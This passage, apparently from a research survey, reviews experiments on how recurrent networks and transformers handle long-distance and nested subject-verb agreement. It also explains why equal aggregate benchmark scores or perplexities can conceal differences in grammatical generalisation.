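In the 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues, distance alone hardly affected the number-prediction network's error rate up to 15 words, and there were very few longer examples. Interference had a much larger effect. When the subject was singular, the error rate was 0.4% with no intervening noun, 0.7% when the last intervening noun was also singular, and 6.5% when it was plural. When the subject was plural, the error rate was 1% with no intervening noun, 1.4% when the last one was also plural, and 5.4% when it was singular. These were natural sentences, so their lengths weren't exactly matched, but adding a matching noun also adds words, and it raised the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

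Linzen and colleagues also changed depth by swapping a single word. The next verb agrees with "toys" after "The toys of the boy", but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy", because "that" begins a new clause. The network predicted the right verb number in all 40 sentences with "of" and in 37 of the 40 with "that".

They then tried a longer phrase, "The houses of/that the man from the office across the street". The network was right with "of" but wrong with "that", where it predicted a plural verb. Matching the verb to the nearest noun, "street", would have correctly given a singular verb. Instead, one of the units that tracked the subject gradually lost the information that a new clause had begun. In this one example, the extra words caused an error only when the network also had to track a nested clause.

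### A language with separate controls for length and depth

Deeply nested clauses are rare in natural text. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, therefore wrote a small artificial language that has one setting for nesting and another for length. Its vocabulary consists of five nouns, five verbs and five fillers. Nouns and verbs are singular or plural, and each verb must agree with its own noun. Fillers, which play the part of adjectives and adverbs, have no number. The main rules, with S for a sentence or clause, N for a noun, V for a verb and A for a filler, are:

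S → NP VP (probability 1 − p₁) or NP S VP (probability p₁)

NP → N (probability 1 − p₂) or A NP (probability p₂)

VP → V (probability 1 − p₂) or A VP (probability p₂)

Each clause has a probability p₁ of containing another clause between its noun and its verb. The probability that a sentence has at least *d* clauses is therefore p₁^(d−1). One sentence in 10,000 has at least five clauses when p₁ is 0.1, and one in 16 when p₁ is 0.5. Raising p₂ adds fillers, which make the sentence longer without adding nouns or clauses.

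Lakretz and colleagues set each probability to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of a million words each. They capped length and depth at the 95th percentile, so that every network had a known maximum for both. They then trained six kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word:

- simple recurrent networks, which update one internal state at every word;
- LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control what the state keeps;
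- ordered-neurons LSTMs, whose design favours nested phrases by letting parts of the memory change more slowly than others;
- stack-RNNs and stack-LSTMs, which have an extra memory that works like a pile, where the last item added is the first one removed.

The test sentences had a depth *d* of 1 to 10 clauses and a spacing *s* of 1 to 16 fillers, or 32, between each noun or verb and the next. This made 170 combinations, with 1,000 sentences for each. With two clauses and a spacing of 2, a sentence looks like this, where *f* is a filler:

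noun (singular) *f f* noun (plural) *f f* verb (plural) *f f* verb (singular)

The testers scored the network's choice of form at each verb. The number of words between the outermost noun and its verb is

(2d − 1)s + (2d − 2)

which is 8 in the example. Greater depth still increases distance, but the grid also contains fair comparisons. One clause with a spacing of 14 and three clauses with a spacing of 2 both put 14 words between the outermost noun and its verb.

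In single-clause sentences, most of the nine LSTMs still made the verb agree at spacings longer than any in their training data. The LSTM trained with both probabilities at 0.5 was trained on spacings of up to 16 and succeeded at 32. The other kinds of network also generalised to longer dependencies, but none of the six kinds generalised systematically to deeper sentences.

The failure of the stack networks is the most surprising. In principle, a stack can solve this task at any depth by adding each noun's number to the top and removing the top one at each verb. The stack-LSTM was almost perfect at most depths and spacings within its training limits, and it handled longer spacings at depths of 1 to 3, but it didn't learn a procedure that worked at greater depths.

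In deeper sentences, the LSTMs' accuracy also fell faster as spacing increased, and for some combinations of spacing and depth it was low even within the training limits. A test that used only single clauses would not have revealed this interaction.

The experiment doesn't fully separate depth from interference, because every nested clause adds another noun. When the nouns differ in grammatical number, deeper sentences also have more attractors. Comparing these sentences with ones whose nouns all have the same number would show how much of the difficulty comes from depth and how much from interference.

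### Why the middle verbs were hardest

Some networks scored above chance on sentences deeper than any in training. Lakretz and colleagues scored each verb separately and found that these networks got only about as many verbs right per sentence as the training sentences had contained. A network that gets the innermost five of ten verbs right and guesses the rest averages 75%, which could pass for partial generalisation even though the network has learned nothing about greater depths.

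Accuracy was highest on the innermost verbs. The LSTM trained with both probabilities at 0.5 also did well on the outermost verb in sentences of more than five clauses, but poorly on the verbs in the middle. The ordered-neurons and stack networks showed the same pattern.

The innermost verb is easy because its noun is the last one the network has read, with only fillers in between. Earlier work had found that many LSTM units carry the latest noun's number for a few words, as long as no noun of the opposite number follows, and that a few long-range units can hold a number despite interference. The network reads the outermost noun first, when it has no other number to store, so a long-range unit can hold that noun's number. A noun in the middle has neither advantage, because later nouns replace its number in the short-range units and a long-range unit has to store its number along with others.

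Lakretz and colleagues tested this account at depths of up to five by switching off units one at a time in one LSTM. No single unit made much difference to accuracy on the innermost verb, as expected if many units store the same information. But switching off unit 23 reduced accuracy on several middle and outer verbs to about chance when their nouns were singular.

In sentences with three clauses, unit 23 stored whether each of the three nouns was singular or plural, using larger and smaller differences in its activity. A unit that stores *k* singular-or-plural values this way needs 2ᵏ distinguishable levels of activity, which is 8 for three nouns and 1,024 for ten. Such a code could work well at small depths and fail at larger ones because the levels get too close together. Longer gaps also weakened the code. With two clauses and a spacing of 12, the unit's activity before the outer verb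 no longer clearly showed whether the first noun was singular or plural.

People have a similar weakness in the middle of nested sentences. They tend to accept a sentence like "The cat that the dog that the boy saw meowed", which lacks a verb for "the dog", but they notice when the first or last verb is missing.

### Length and depth in transformers

Recurrent networks must compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size. A transformer can access every earlier word in its context, so it might not have the same trouble with depth. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) tested this with a small transformer and a language made only of brackets and the letter "a". Each string has one or more groups, with a single "a" inside one or more pairs of brackets in each group, as in ((a))(a). After an opening bracket, the next symbol is another opening bracket with probability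 0.8 and "a" with probability 0.2.

The tests lengthened the context in two ways. Repeating `(a)` added length at constant depth, while repeating the opening bracket made the string deeper with every symbol. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in all the test contexts. The transformer's error stayed low as the shallow contexts grew longer, but increased as the deep contexts did.

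Rarity in training is unlikely to explain the difference. About 13% of strings in this language begin with ten opening brackets (0.8⁹), while fewer than one in nine million begin with ten repetitions of (a) (0.2¹⁰ is an upper limit). The deep contexts don't require counting either, since the last bracket alone is enough to predict the next symbol correctly at every depth. The results hardly changed when Schulz and colleagues put other material, even ungrammatical material, in front of the deep string, which shows that the difficulty came from the part of the string that was still unfinished.

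They also tested GPT-5.1 Instant, a 2025 model, on arithmetic expressions. It solved five out of five long chains of shallow operations but only two out of five expressions that had fewer terms but were nested seven levels deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which works through a problem before answering, solved them all. This is only an illustration because there were so few expressions, and arithmetic also requires calculation, which agreement doesn't.

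English sentences with nested clauses are hard for larger models too. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models with questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Without their reasoning modes, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% correct with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six.

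This drop reflects more than depth. Each extra clause adds a noun and about four words, so the distance between the first noun and its verb grows from about 4 words to 24. The questions test understanding of who did what rather than agreement, and some require tracing chains of cause and effect. From the third level on, the models did better when the events were plausible, so they were partly relying on meaning.

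Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, separated the variables more carefully. They added distance with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". They added depth with sentences like "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject stays next to its verb. They measured how well a probe could recover the subject-verb link from the internal activity of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, rather than which verb form the models preferred.

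A distance of only three words lowered the probe's accuracy by about 40 points. Greater depth also lowered accuracy when distance stayed constant. In centre-embedded sentences, however, the probe found the inner links more easily than the outer ones, because the inner subjects were closer to their verbs. Distance had more influence than depth here, the reverse of the result with brackets.

The probe may have caused part of that reversal. Most of the links in its training data were between neighbouring words, so it may have learned to prefer short links even where the language model represents long ones well. Intervening nouns also affected the probe differently from a model choosing a verb form, where a noun of the opposite number to the subject usually causes the errors. A noun just before the verb misled the probe more when it had the same number as the subject, probably because such a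 noun could itself be the verb's subject.

### Results from natural-language test suites

Test suites for natural languages cover much more grammar than these experiments, but they rarely isolate distance. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models on 1,761 sentence pairs in Quebec French, covering 20 grammatical phenomena. They classed long-distance dependencies as still challenging, between the phenomena that models had mastered and those that no model had solved.

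The table compares Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models tested, with the majority choice of twelve native speakers. Subject islands are subjects from which a question word can't be moved, as in the unacceptable "Who did stories about amuse you?" The relative pronoun *dont* means "of which" or "whose". An orphaned preposition has no noun after it, like "with" in "the friend I went with".

| Phenomenon | Qwen2.5-72B | People |
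|---|---|---|
| Verb endings *-é* and *-er* | 99% | 93% |
| Past participle agreement | 94% | 91% |
| Subject islands | 90% | 75% |
| Parasitic dependencies with *dont* | 78% | 77% |
| Word meaning | 65% | 81% |
| Orphaned prepositions | 60% | 84% |

Both the model and people scored lower on dependencies with *dont* than on verb endings, and the model did slightly better than people on *dont*. Its largest shortfalls were on word meaning and orphaned prepositions. The ranking shows that some constructions are harder than others, but not that distance makes them harder, because the suite doesn't test the same construction at several distances. The *dont* and subject-island phenomena also have only 60 pairs each, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

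Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing one construction at different distances. They tested 25 models on agreement in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, and wrote harder versions of some of their test sentences. "Las voluntarias cayeron enfermas" ("The volunteers fell ill") became "Las voluntarias que ayudaron a los refugiados cayeron enfermas" ("The volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill"). The adjective "enfermas" must agree with the feminine "voluntarias". The added relative clause puts five more words between them, including a masculine noun, so distance, interference and depth all increase together.

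Most of the harder versions were only a little more difficult, and some models even did better on them. If accuracy stays level when distance, interference and depth all increase, none of them had a large effect for increases of that size, unless something else in the added clause made up for the loss. But even the best models had trouble with the harder sentences with predicative complements, such as an adjective describing how someone left. Salamandra-7B, the strongest multilingual model, gave the correct Russian form an average of only 52% of the probability shared between the correct and incorrect forms. This drop is harder to interpret, because the test can't show whether distance, the extra noun or the extra clause was responsible.

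Two further changes to the Spanish sentences show that other properties matter. Most models improved when Táboas García and Wanner replaced phrases like "who collaborates with the veterinarians" with phrases like "who tests the equipment", possibly because equipment is a less plausible subject for the main verb. They also reordered a relative clause so that its subject came before its verb. This moved the attractor away from the main verb while keeping the number of words, nouns and clauses the same. They expected the change to help, but most models did worse, perhaps because the two verbs were now next to each other.

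### What a test of distance must vary

To support a claim about distance, a test must vary the number of words between subject and verb while keeping the intervening nouns and the nesting constant, and must do so at more than one level of interference and depth. A system that matches each verb to the nearest noun passes "The author near the very old pilot laughs", however many adjectives the tester adds, because "author" and "pilot" are both singular. It passes a version with a nested clause for the same reason. It fails only when the nouns differ in number, so steady accuracy across distances is much stronger evidence of long-range generalisation when every sentence contains an attractor, an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's.

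Varying one thing at a time from an easy baseline also misses interactions. The LSTMs that Lakretz and colleagues tested handled long gaps in single clauses but lost accuracy faster over such gaps in deeper sentences. A test needs combinations of distance and depth to find a weakness like this.

A workable design could have four distances, three noun conditions (no intervening noun, a matching noun and an attractor) and two depths, which makes 24 combinations. Adverbs and adjectives can increase the distance. A clause like "who sang loudly" adds depth without adding a noun, and its past-tense verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects. With 200 pairs per combination, the test would need 4,800 pairs, and an accuracy of 90% in one combination would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Half the subjects should be plural, so that a preference for one verb form can't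 raise the score.

The tester also needs to know which combinations appeared in the training data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of what models carry over from one language to another, treats attractors and nested clauses as separate kinds of evidence for the agreement rule. Its training texts leave out sentences with noun phrases between subject and verb, and sentences nested beyond a chosen depth. A model trained on text filtered like this could be tested on familiar distances combined with new attractors or depths, or on new distances combined with familiar attractors or depths. Success at a new distance would then support a claim about distance, but only for the kinds of nouns and the depths tested.

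## What follows when two models have equal aggregate scores

Suppose that two language models each get 90% of the pairs in a test suite right. To conclude that they are equally good at grammar, we need four premises:

1. Because their measured scores are equal, their average accuracy is equal on all sentences of the sort that the suite samples.
2. Because their averages are equal, their accuracy is equal on each kind of sentence in the suite.
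3. Because their accuracy is equal on each kind of sentence in the suite, it is also equal on other kinds, such as longer ones.
4. Each model is typical of its design, so another training run would have given much the same result.

Whether the two models are typical matters only if the conclusion is about designs or training methods rather than those particular models, as it usually is in research papers. Each of the four premises can be false.

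### Chance differences between scores

Two runs of the same training method can differ by more than a point on BLiMP. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models learn language better if they first train on artificial strings of brackets. The researchers trained three models of each type from different random seeds, all with three billion parameters. The baseline models, which skipped the brackets, varied by 1.6 points on BLiMP. The measured effect of the brackets ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

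Sampling error on BLiMP's 67,000 pairs is only about 0.15 points, so most of the 1.6 points probably reflects real differences between the trained models. Two methods could therefore get equal scores from one run each even though one is a point better on average. The problem was smaller for the average over a broader set of tasks, where the baselines stayed within 0.5 points of each other and the brackets raised it by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed.

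### How a small lead offsets a large deficit

Even if two averages are exactly equal, accuracy on a rare kind of sentence can be very different. Take one condition with weight w and treat all the other items as a single group. Let d be model A's accuracy minus model B's in that condition, and let g be the same difference on the other items. Since each average is a weighted sum, the difference between the two averages is

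D = w × d + (1 − w) × g

If the averages are equal, D is zero, and so

d = −((1 − w)/w) × g

The minus sign means that whichever model is better in the rare condition is worse elsewhere. The gap in the rare condition can be larger than the gap elsewhere by a factor of (1 − w)/w.

| Weight of the condition | Factor (1 − w)/w | Deficit offset by a 0.1-point lead elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 points |
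| 10% | 9 | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 points |
| 0.25% | 399 | 39.9 points |

The weight in the last row is the share of Wikipedia sentences that have three or more attractors. A model can score 40 points lower than another on these sentences and still have the same average if it scores 0.1 points higher on the rest. Even if one model got all of these sentences wrong and the other got them all right, a lead of about 0.25 points on the rest would make their averages equal.

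Rounding alone can hide a gap of the same size. Two scores that both round to 99.2% can differ by almost 0.1 points. If the models are equally accurate on the other 99.75% of sentences, their accuracy in the rare condition differs by D/w, which can be almost 40 points.

This arithmetic shows only that two models with equal averages can differ in how well they handle easy and hard sentences. If the same improvements that help with easy sentences also help with hard ones, models with equal averages will usually perform similarly on both. Only experiments can show how often they differ.

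### The LSTM and the transformer of 2018

In the best-known example, *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) compared an LSTM with a transformer. In the first version of the paper, the transformer had the better perplexity, 71.39 against 75.17, but was worse at subject-verb agreement.

Marvin and Linzen used this result to introduce their own test suite. They wrote that the transformer had made three times as many errors as the LSTM on difficult agreement sentences. In their view, the LSTM had learned more robust syntax, but this had little effect on its perplexity because such sentences are rare. The comparison became the standard example of a model with better perplexity but worse grammar.

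The arithmetic behind that explanation is sound. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is a verb whose subject is hard to find. If the LSTM assigned ten times as much probability to the correct form of every such verb, its perplexity would fall only from 75.17 to about 75.00. That drop is less than a twentieth of the transformer's lead.

But the example no longer held in a later version of the paper. Tran and colleagues had first used fixed hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. They then searched for the best settings for each model, and the LSTM now had the better perplexity too, 67.06 against 69.14. It was still better at agreement, and its advantage grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors.

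In the corrected comparison, the model with the lower perplexity also handles agreement better. The perplexities differ by only 3%, which ranks the models correctly but doesn't show that the gap in agreement widens on harder sentences. The correction also shows that poor settings for one model can cause a reversal between the two.

### Perplexity as a predictor of grammatical accuracy

Evidence from many models is more informative than a comparison of two. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained 68 LSTMs with different settings in each of four languages. They tested agreement between words separated by at least three others. Some sentences came from real texts. In others, they replaced the content words at random, as in "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", so that the models could not use meaning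 as a cue.

Models with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate in every language. The correlation ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English, so perplexity accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy in Hebrew and 61% in English. Gulordava and colleagues concluded that learning abstract syntax helps a model predict words in general.

They also retested the 2016 finding that language models do badly on sentences with several attractors. On sentences from the same collection, their LSTM was much more accurate than the Google model from that study and nearly as accurate as the network trained specifically to predict verb number. They attributed the improvement to careful tuning but left open which differences mattered most.

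Marvin and Linzen's own models give the same picture. If each of the ten agreement constructions counts equally, accuracy rises as perplexity falls:

| Model | Perplexity | Average agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 157.5 | 56% |
| LSTM | 78.65 | 71% |
| LSTM with grammatical labels | 61.10 | 79% |

Marvin and Linzen called this "an unsatisfying outcome" because they had hoped to separate perplexity from grammatical ability. They had expected it, though, since each model used richer information than the one before. Lower perplexity still did not bring higher accuracy on every construction. On sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", the LSTM with grammatical labels scored 93%, while the ordinary LSTM, which had higher perplexity, scored 99%.

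Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They trained four kinds of neural model and a 5-gram model on four amounts of newspaper text, from 1 million to 42 million tokens, and tested the 20 resulting combinations on 34 suites, most with 20 to 30 items.

Most items required a model to get several comparisons right at once. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", for example, readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb until they reach "found". To pass the item, a model must assign "found" a higher probability when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", and when "who was" comes before "kicked". The choice between "kicked" and "forgotten" must also matter less after "who was". Random guessing would pass about 25% of all items.

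Perplexity and suite scores agreed at the extremes. Among the neural models, GPT-2 had the worst perplexity and suite scores when trained on the two smaller corpora, and the best when trained on the two larger ones. Between those extremes, the two measures had no simple relationship. For example, a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) learns from parsed sentences and predicts their phrase structure along with their words. After training on 42 million tokens, its perplexity was 69.6, worse than an LSTM's 57.1. But averaged over the four corpora, the RNNG did clearly better than the LSTM on the suites.

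Some of these perplexities are hard to compare. The models trained on more text had larger vocabularies, which can raise perplexity, and Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 used the original GPT-2's word pieces, which came from a much larger collection of text. When they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, with the same network design and training text, perplexity was still good but the suite scores fell sharply. They describe this result as preliminary.

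For five test suites, Hu and colleagues also inserted a grammatically irrelevant phrase before the words being scored. This lowered scores more for some types of model than for others. GPT-2-XL, the largest model they tested, scored close to 100% with and without the phrase. Two models with similar scores on the original suites could therefore score differently on the modified ones.

More recent studies are also divided. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline model with seven versions trained on altered text. All seven had a lower loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out text and a higher average score across five general benchmarks, but the ranking of the models by loss did not closely match their ranking by accuracy. *Anything Goes?* (2025) trains models on versions of natural languages with different word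 orders inside noun phrases. Perplexity was no worse for orders that no known language uses, but models generalised less well from those orders in a targeted test.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Across a wide range of perplexities, such as 157 to 61, the model that predicts words better is usually also better at grammar, but that correlation is little help in comparing models whose perplexities are almost the same. In Italian, for instance, the five best LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues had perplexities of about 45.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their accuracy on agreement between two verbs joined by "and" or a similar word averaged 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. With only 18 test sentences for this construction, the standard deviation is only about two sentences, but it shows that perplexity only loosely constrains accuracy on a single construction.

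### Models with a perplexity of 14.9

A direct test of the inference needs models with equal perplexity and separate grammar scores. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. GiLT is a transformer that builds a graph of the links between words as it processes a sentence, and uses the graph to set how much attention each earlier word receives. It uses three features of the graph: the number of links each word has (degree), the number of links between two words (distance), and the number of links between a word and the root of the graph (depth). Two further settings take the direction of links into account when calculating degree and distance.

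Huang and colleagues compared GiLT with an ordinary transformer and with five versions of GiLT that each lacked one feature or setting. They tested all seven on a tenth of BLiMP and on the 2020 suites.

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | 2020 suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 14.8 | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| GiLT | 14.9 | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| GiLT without degree | 14.9 | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| GiLT without depth | 14.9 | 76.4% | 73.8% |
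| GiLT without distance | 14.9 | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| GiLT without direction in degree | 14.9 | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| GiLT without direction in distance | 14.9 | 76.2% | 77.0% |

GiLT scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary transformer on BLiMP and 7.6 points higher on the 2020 suites, with almost the same perplexity. Among the six versions with a perplexity of 14.9, suite scores ranged from 73.8% to 79.7%. Removing depth raised the BLiMP score by 0.7 points but lowered the suite score by 5.9. Across the six versions, the correlation between the two grammar scores is about −0.2.

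The gain of 0.6 points on BLiMP is too small to interpret. A tenth of BLiMP is 6,700 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and retraining the same model could change the score by more than that. The gain of 7.6 points is much larger than the sampling error, but Huang and colleagues report only one score for each model, so some of the gain could still come from the random seed.

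Another of their experiments is a reason for caution in interpreting the 7.6 points. They trained the original GPT-2 further on newspaper text, without any graphs. Its BLiMP score rose by 0.3 points and its score on the 2020 suites by 5.2. Adding the graphs raised the scores by a further 0.1 and 0.9 points. Scores on the suites therefore depend strongly on the kind of text a model has trained on, and a gap in them isn't necessarily a gap in knowledge of grammar.

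### Equal scores on familiar sentences

The test sentences in most benchmarks resemble the training data. Models can score almost equally on such a test and still behave very differently on other kinds of sentences. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) demonstrates this clearly. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a transformer from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and used the same training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

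On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to give the same answers. All the copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong, and two copies chosen at random agreed on 93.1% of examples on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that require some knowledge of syntax. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would score 50%. The ordinary test could have revealed this only if it had contained many such pairs. If they made up 1.8% of the test, a gap of 66 points would change the average by only 1.2 points, which is the full range of the copies' scores on that test.

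The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the syntactic test's six main categories. The task also differs from the minimal-pair tests in this report, since the copies learned to classify pairs of sentences instead of predicting words. The experiment shows that models with near-identical scores can have very different syntactic behaviour, but it doesn't show how common this is among language models.

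Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, found an even sharper contrast on an artificial task. An LSTM had to replace each input symbol with a group of symbols belonging to it. The training inputs were 5 to 10 symbols long, and none repeated a symbol. Weber et al. trained 50 models that differed only in their random seeds, and every model scored above 99.7% on new inputs of the same kind.

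Weber and colleagues also tested inputs with repeated symbols, shorter inputs of 1 to 4 symbols and longer inputs of 11 to 15. The replacement rule is enough to handle all of these. The table shows the results for two of the models and the range over all 50.

| Test inputs | Seed 5740 | Seed 10000 | All 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.73% to 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70% | 98.55% | 45.70% to 99.85% |
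| Shorter | 56.55% | 32.80% | 32.80% to 96.35% |
| Longer | 97.60% | 0.15% | 0.15% to 97.60% |

The two models have the same standard score to two decimal places. One handles longer inputs almost perfectly but fails on more than half of inputs with repeated symbols, while the other does the reverse. Across all 50 models, accuracy on repeated symbols was negatively correlated with accuracy on longer inputs (−0.71). Neither model is better on both, so a more precise standard score would not show which to prefer.

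Architecture and training method can also produce such differences. In the second part of their study, Tran and colleagues tested the LSTM and the transformer on logical relations between formulas. The two were about equally accurate after training on formulas of every length in the test. When the researchers left the longer formulas out of training, the LSTM did better on them than the transformer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a similar result for two ways of training models to reason. With enough training data, ordinary step-by-step reasoning matched a recursive method on problems like those in training. On problems whose solutions were only modestly longer, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive method remained accurate.

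### Agreement between random seeds

If seeds matter this much, comparing one model of each design may reveal little about the designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, discusses this problem as underspecification, where models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can differ substantially on other kinds of data. Its simulations show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

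An average can also hide how results vary between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained transformers on a counting task. Networks from every seed were nearly perfect at length 30, which was within the training range. At length 60, all of them failed at one network depth, but at some other sizes the seeds split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. If half the seeds score 100% and half score 0%, the mean of 50% describes none of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that certain abilities also appear suddenly, and at random points in training, in language models with up to 410 million parameters.

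But seeds often agree closely. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained models on 96 artificial languages, with three seeds for each. They tested 34 grammatical phenomena with minimal pairs, including how each language forms phrases like "John's destruction of the city". On a scale from 0 to 1, the median disagreement between seeds was only 0.02. The mean was higher, at 0.061, because seeds disagreed much more in a minority of cases. In a tenth of cases, disagreement was 0.16 or more. Disagreement was larger on harder phenomena.

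Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with the BERT experiment. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's test sentences followed the same grammar as the training text, which gave their models evidence about each rule. The BERT copies agreed closely on examples like those in training, but differed on a kind of example for which the training data provided little guidance.

Two models trained from different seeds can have much the same perplexity while disagreeing about rare words, because frequent words dominate the average. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of such models differ as training proceeds. The predictions became similar faster and more reliably for frequent words, and for function words such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. Late in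 training, larger models converged again after a period of divergence, but smaller ones never did. These results don't show whether the models also disagree about rare constructions made of common words, which would need a separate test.

### What equal scores do support

Two models with equal aggregate scores should make about the same number of errors overall, within sampling error, on sentences with the same mix of types as the test, which is enough for many practical purposes.

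Equal aggregate scores are more informative about individual conditions when both scores are high. If two models have the same average error E, their error rates on a condition that makes up a fraction w of the suite can differ by at most E/w, because neither error rate can exceed that limit. Two models that both score 99% on a suite in which half the sentences contain attractors therefore differ by at most 2 points on those sentences. But each of BLiMP's 67 sets makes up only about 1.5% of the total, so both models would need to score about 99.85% overall to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points on every set. At 80% accuracy, two models with equal totals could differ by any amount on a single set.

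To claim that two models are equally accurate on a particular kind of sentence, the tester has to measure that kind separately and with enough items. A random sample of 10,000 sentences contains only about 25 with three or more attractors, which is too few. If both models are right about half the time on these sentences, and each is tested on a separate sample, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Finding no significant difference would then be very weak evidence of equality. About 770 such sentences for each model would narrow the 95% confidence interval to 5 points either side of the measured difference.

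To claim that two designs are equally good, researchers also need to train each one several times and report every result, because a mean can combine complete successes with complete failures. Even then, the claim covers only the kinds of sentence in the test. Two designs that match at every distance up to 15 words may still differ at 20.

Equal averages are not evidence of a hidden difference, either. Lower perplexity usually goes with better grammar when models differ widely in perplexity, and models trained from different random seeds usually behave alike on rules for which the training text gives plenty of evidence. Equal scores are the weakest evidence of equal ability in conditions that are rare in both the training data and the test, such as long dependencies with several attractors.

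## How a model can pass a test without the grammatical rule

A model could get every sentence in a test right, including the long ones, by using a shortcut instead of the grammatical rule. A shortcut is a simpler regularity that gives the same answers as the rule on those sentences. Researchers check for this in two main ways. They can give the test to a baseline, a system too simple to represent the rule, and see whether it passes too. Or they can rewrite the sentences so that the shortcut no longer helps.

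### Frequent word sequences

The statement "The little boy who is crying is hurt" contains "is" twice. To turn it into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" of the main clause to the front, which gives "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" Moving the other "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Choosing correctly seems to require knowing which "is" belongs to the main clause.

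In 2001, Lewis and Elman showed that a recurrent network could tell the two questions apart. But as Linzen explains, a bigram model can do it too. A bigram model predicts each word from only the word before it, so it cannot represent clauses at all. The two questions differ in just three pairs of neighbouring words, and some invented probabilities show what happens:

| Grammatical question | Probability | Ungrammatical question | Probability |
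|---|---|---|---|
| "is" after "who" | 0.2 | "crying" after "who" | 0.00001 |
| "crying" after "is" | 0.001 | "is" after "crying" | 0.02 |
| "hurt" after "crying" | 0.0005 | "hurt" after "is" | 0.001 |
| **Product** | **1 in 10 million** | **Product** | **1 in 5 billion** |

The grammatical question is 500 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, entirely because "who is" is a common sequence and "who crying" is not. In the other two rows, the probabilities are higher for the ungrammatical question.

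A test can control for this by using questions whose wrong version contains no such giveaway. For example, moving the wrong auxiliary in "My walrus that will eat can giggle" gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", where "that eat" is an ordinary sequence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) notes that early n-gram learners failed when the test moved to other sentence types. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used a stricter test on LSTMs and transformers trained on speech to children. Each model had to give the correct question a higher probability than several wrong ones built from the same statement. Neither type of model showed preferences that fit the rule. Children apply it consistently by four years and seven months, although fewer than 0.1% of the sentences they hear show which auxiliary to move. These models were trained on much less text than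 commercial ones, so their failure is weak evidence about larger systems.

A model can also pass a test made of sentences from linguistics textbooks without the grammatical rule. Linzen describes a study by Lau and colleagues in which the frequency of the rarest word pair in each sentence predicted people's judgements of textbook sentences better than any other measure tested, including the probability that a recurrent network gave to the whole sentence.

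Templates can also introduce cues. In 2019, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen adapted a method from psychology called priming. People who have just read a sentence with a certain structure expect that structure more. The researchers trained existing LSTMs a little further on 20 sentences of one type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", and then measured how surprising new sentences were to the models. Surprise fell more for sentences of the same type than for sentences of other types. The researchers took this as evidence that LSTMs represent syntactic structure.

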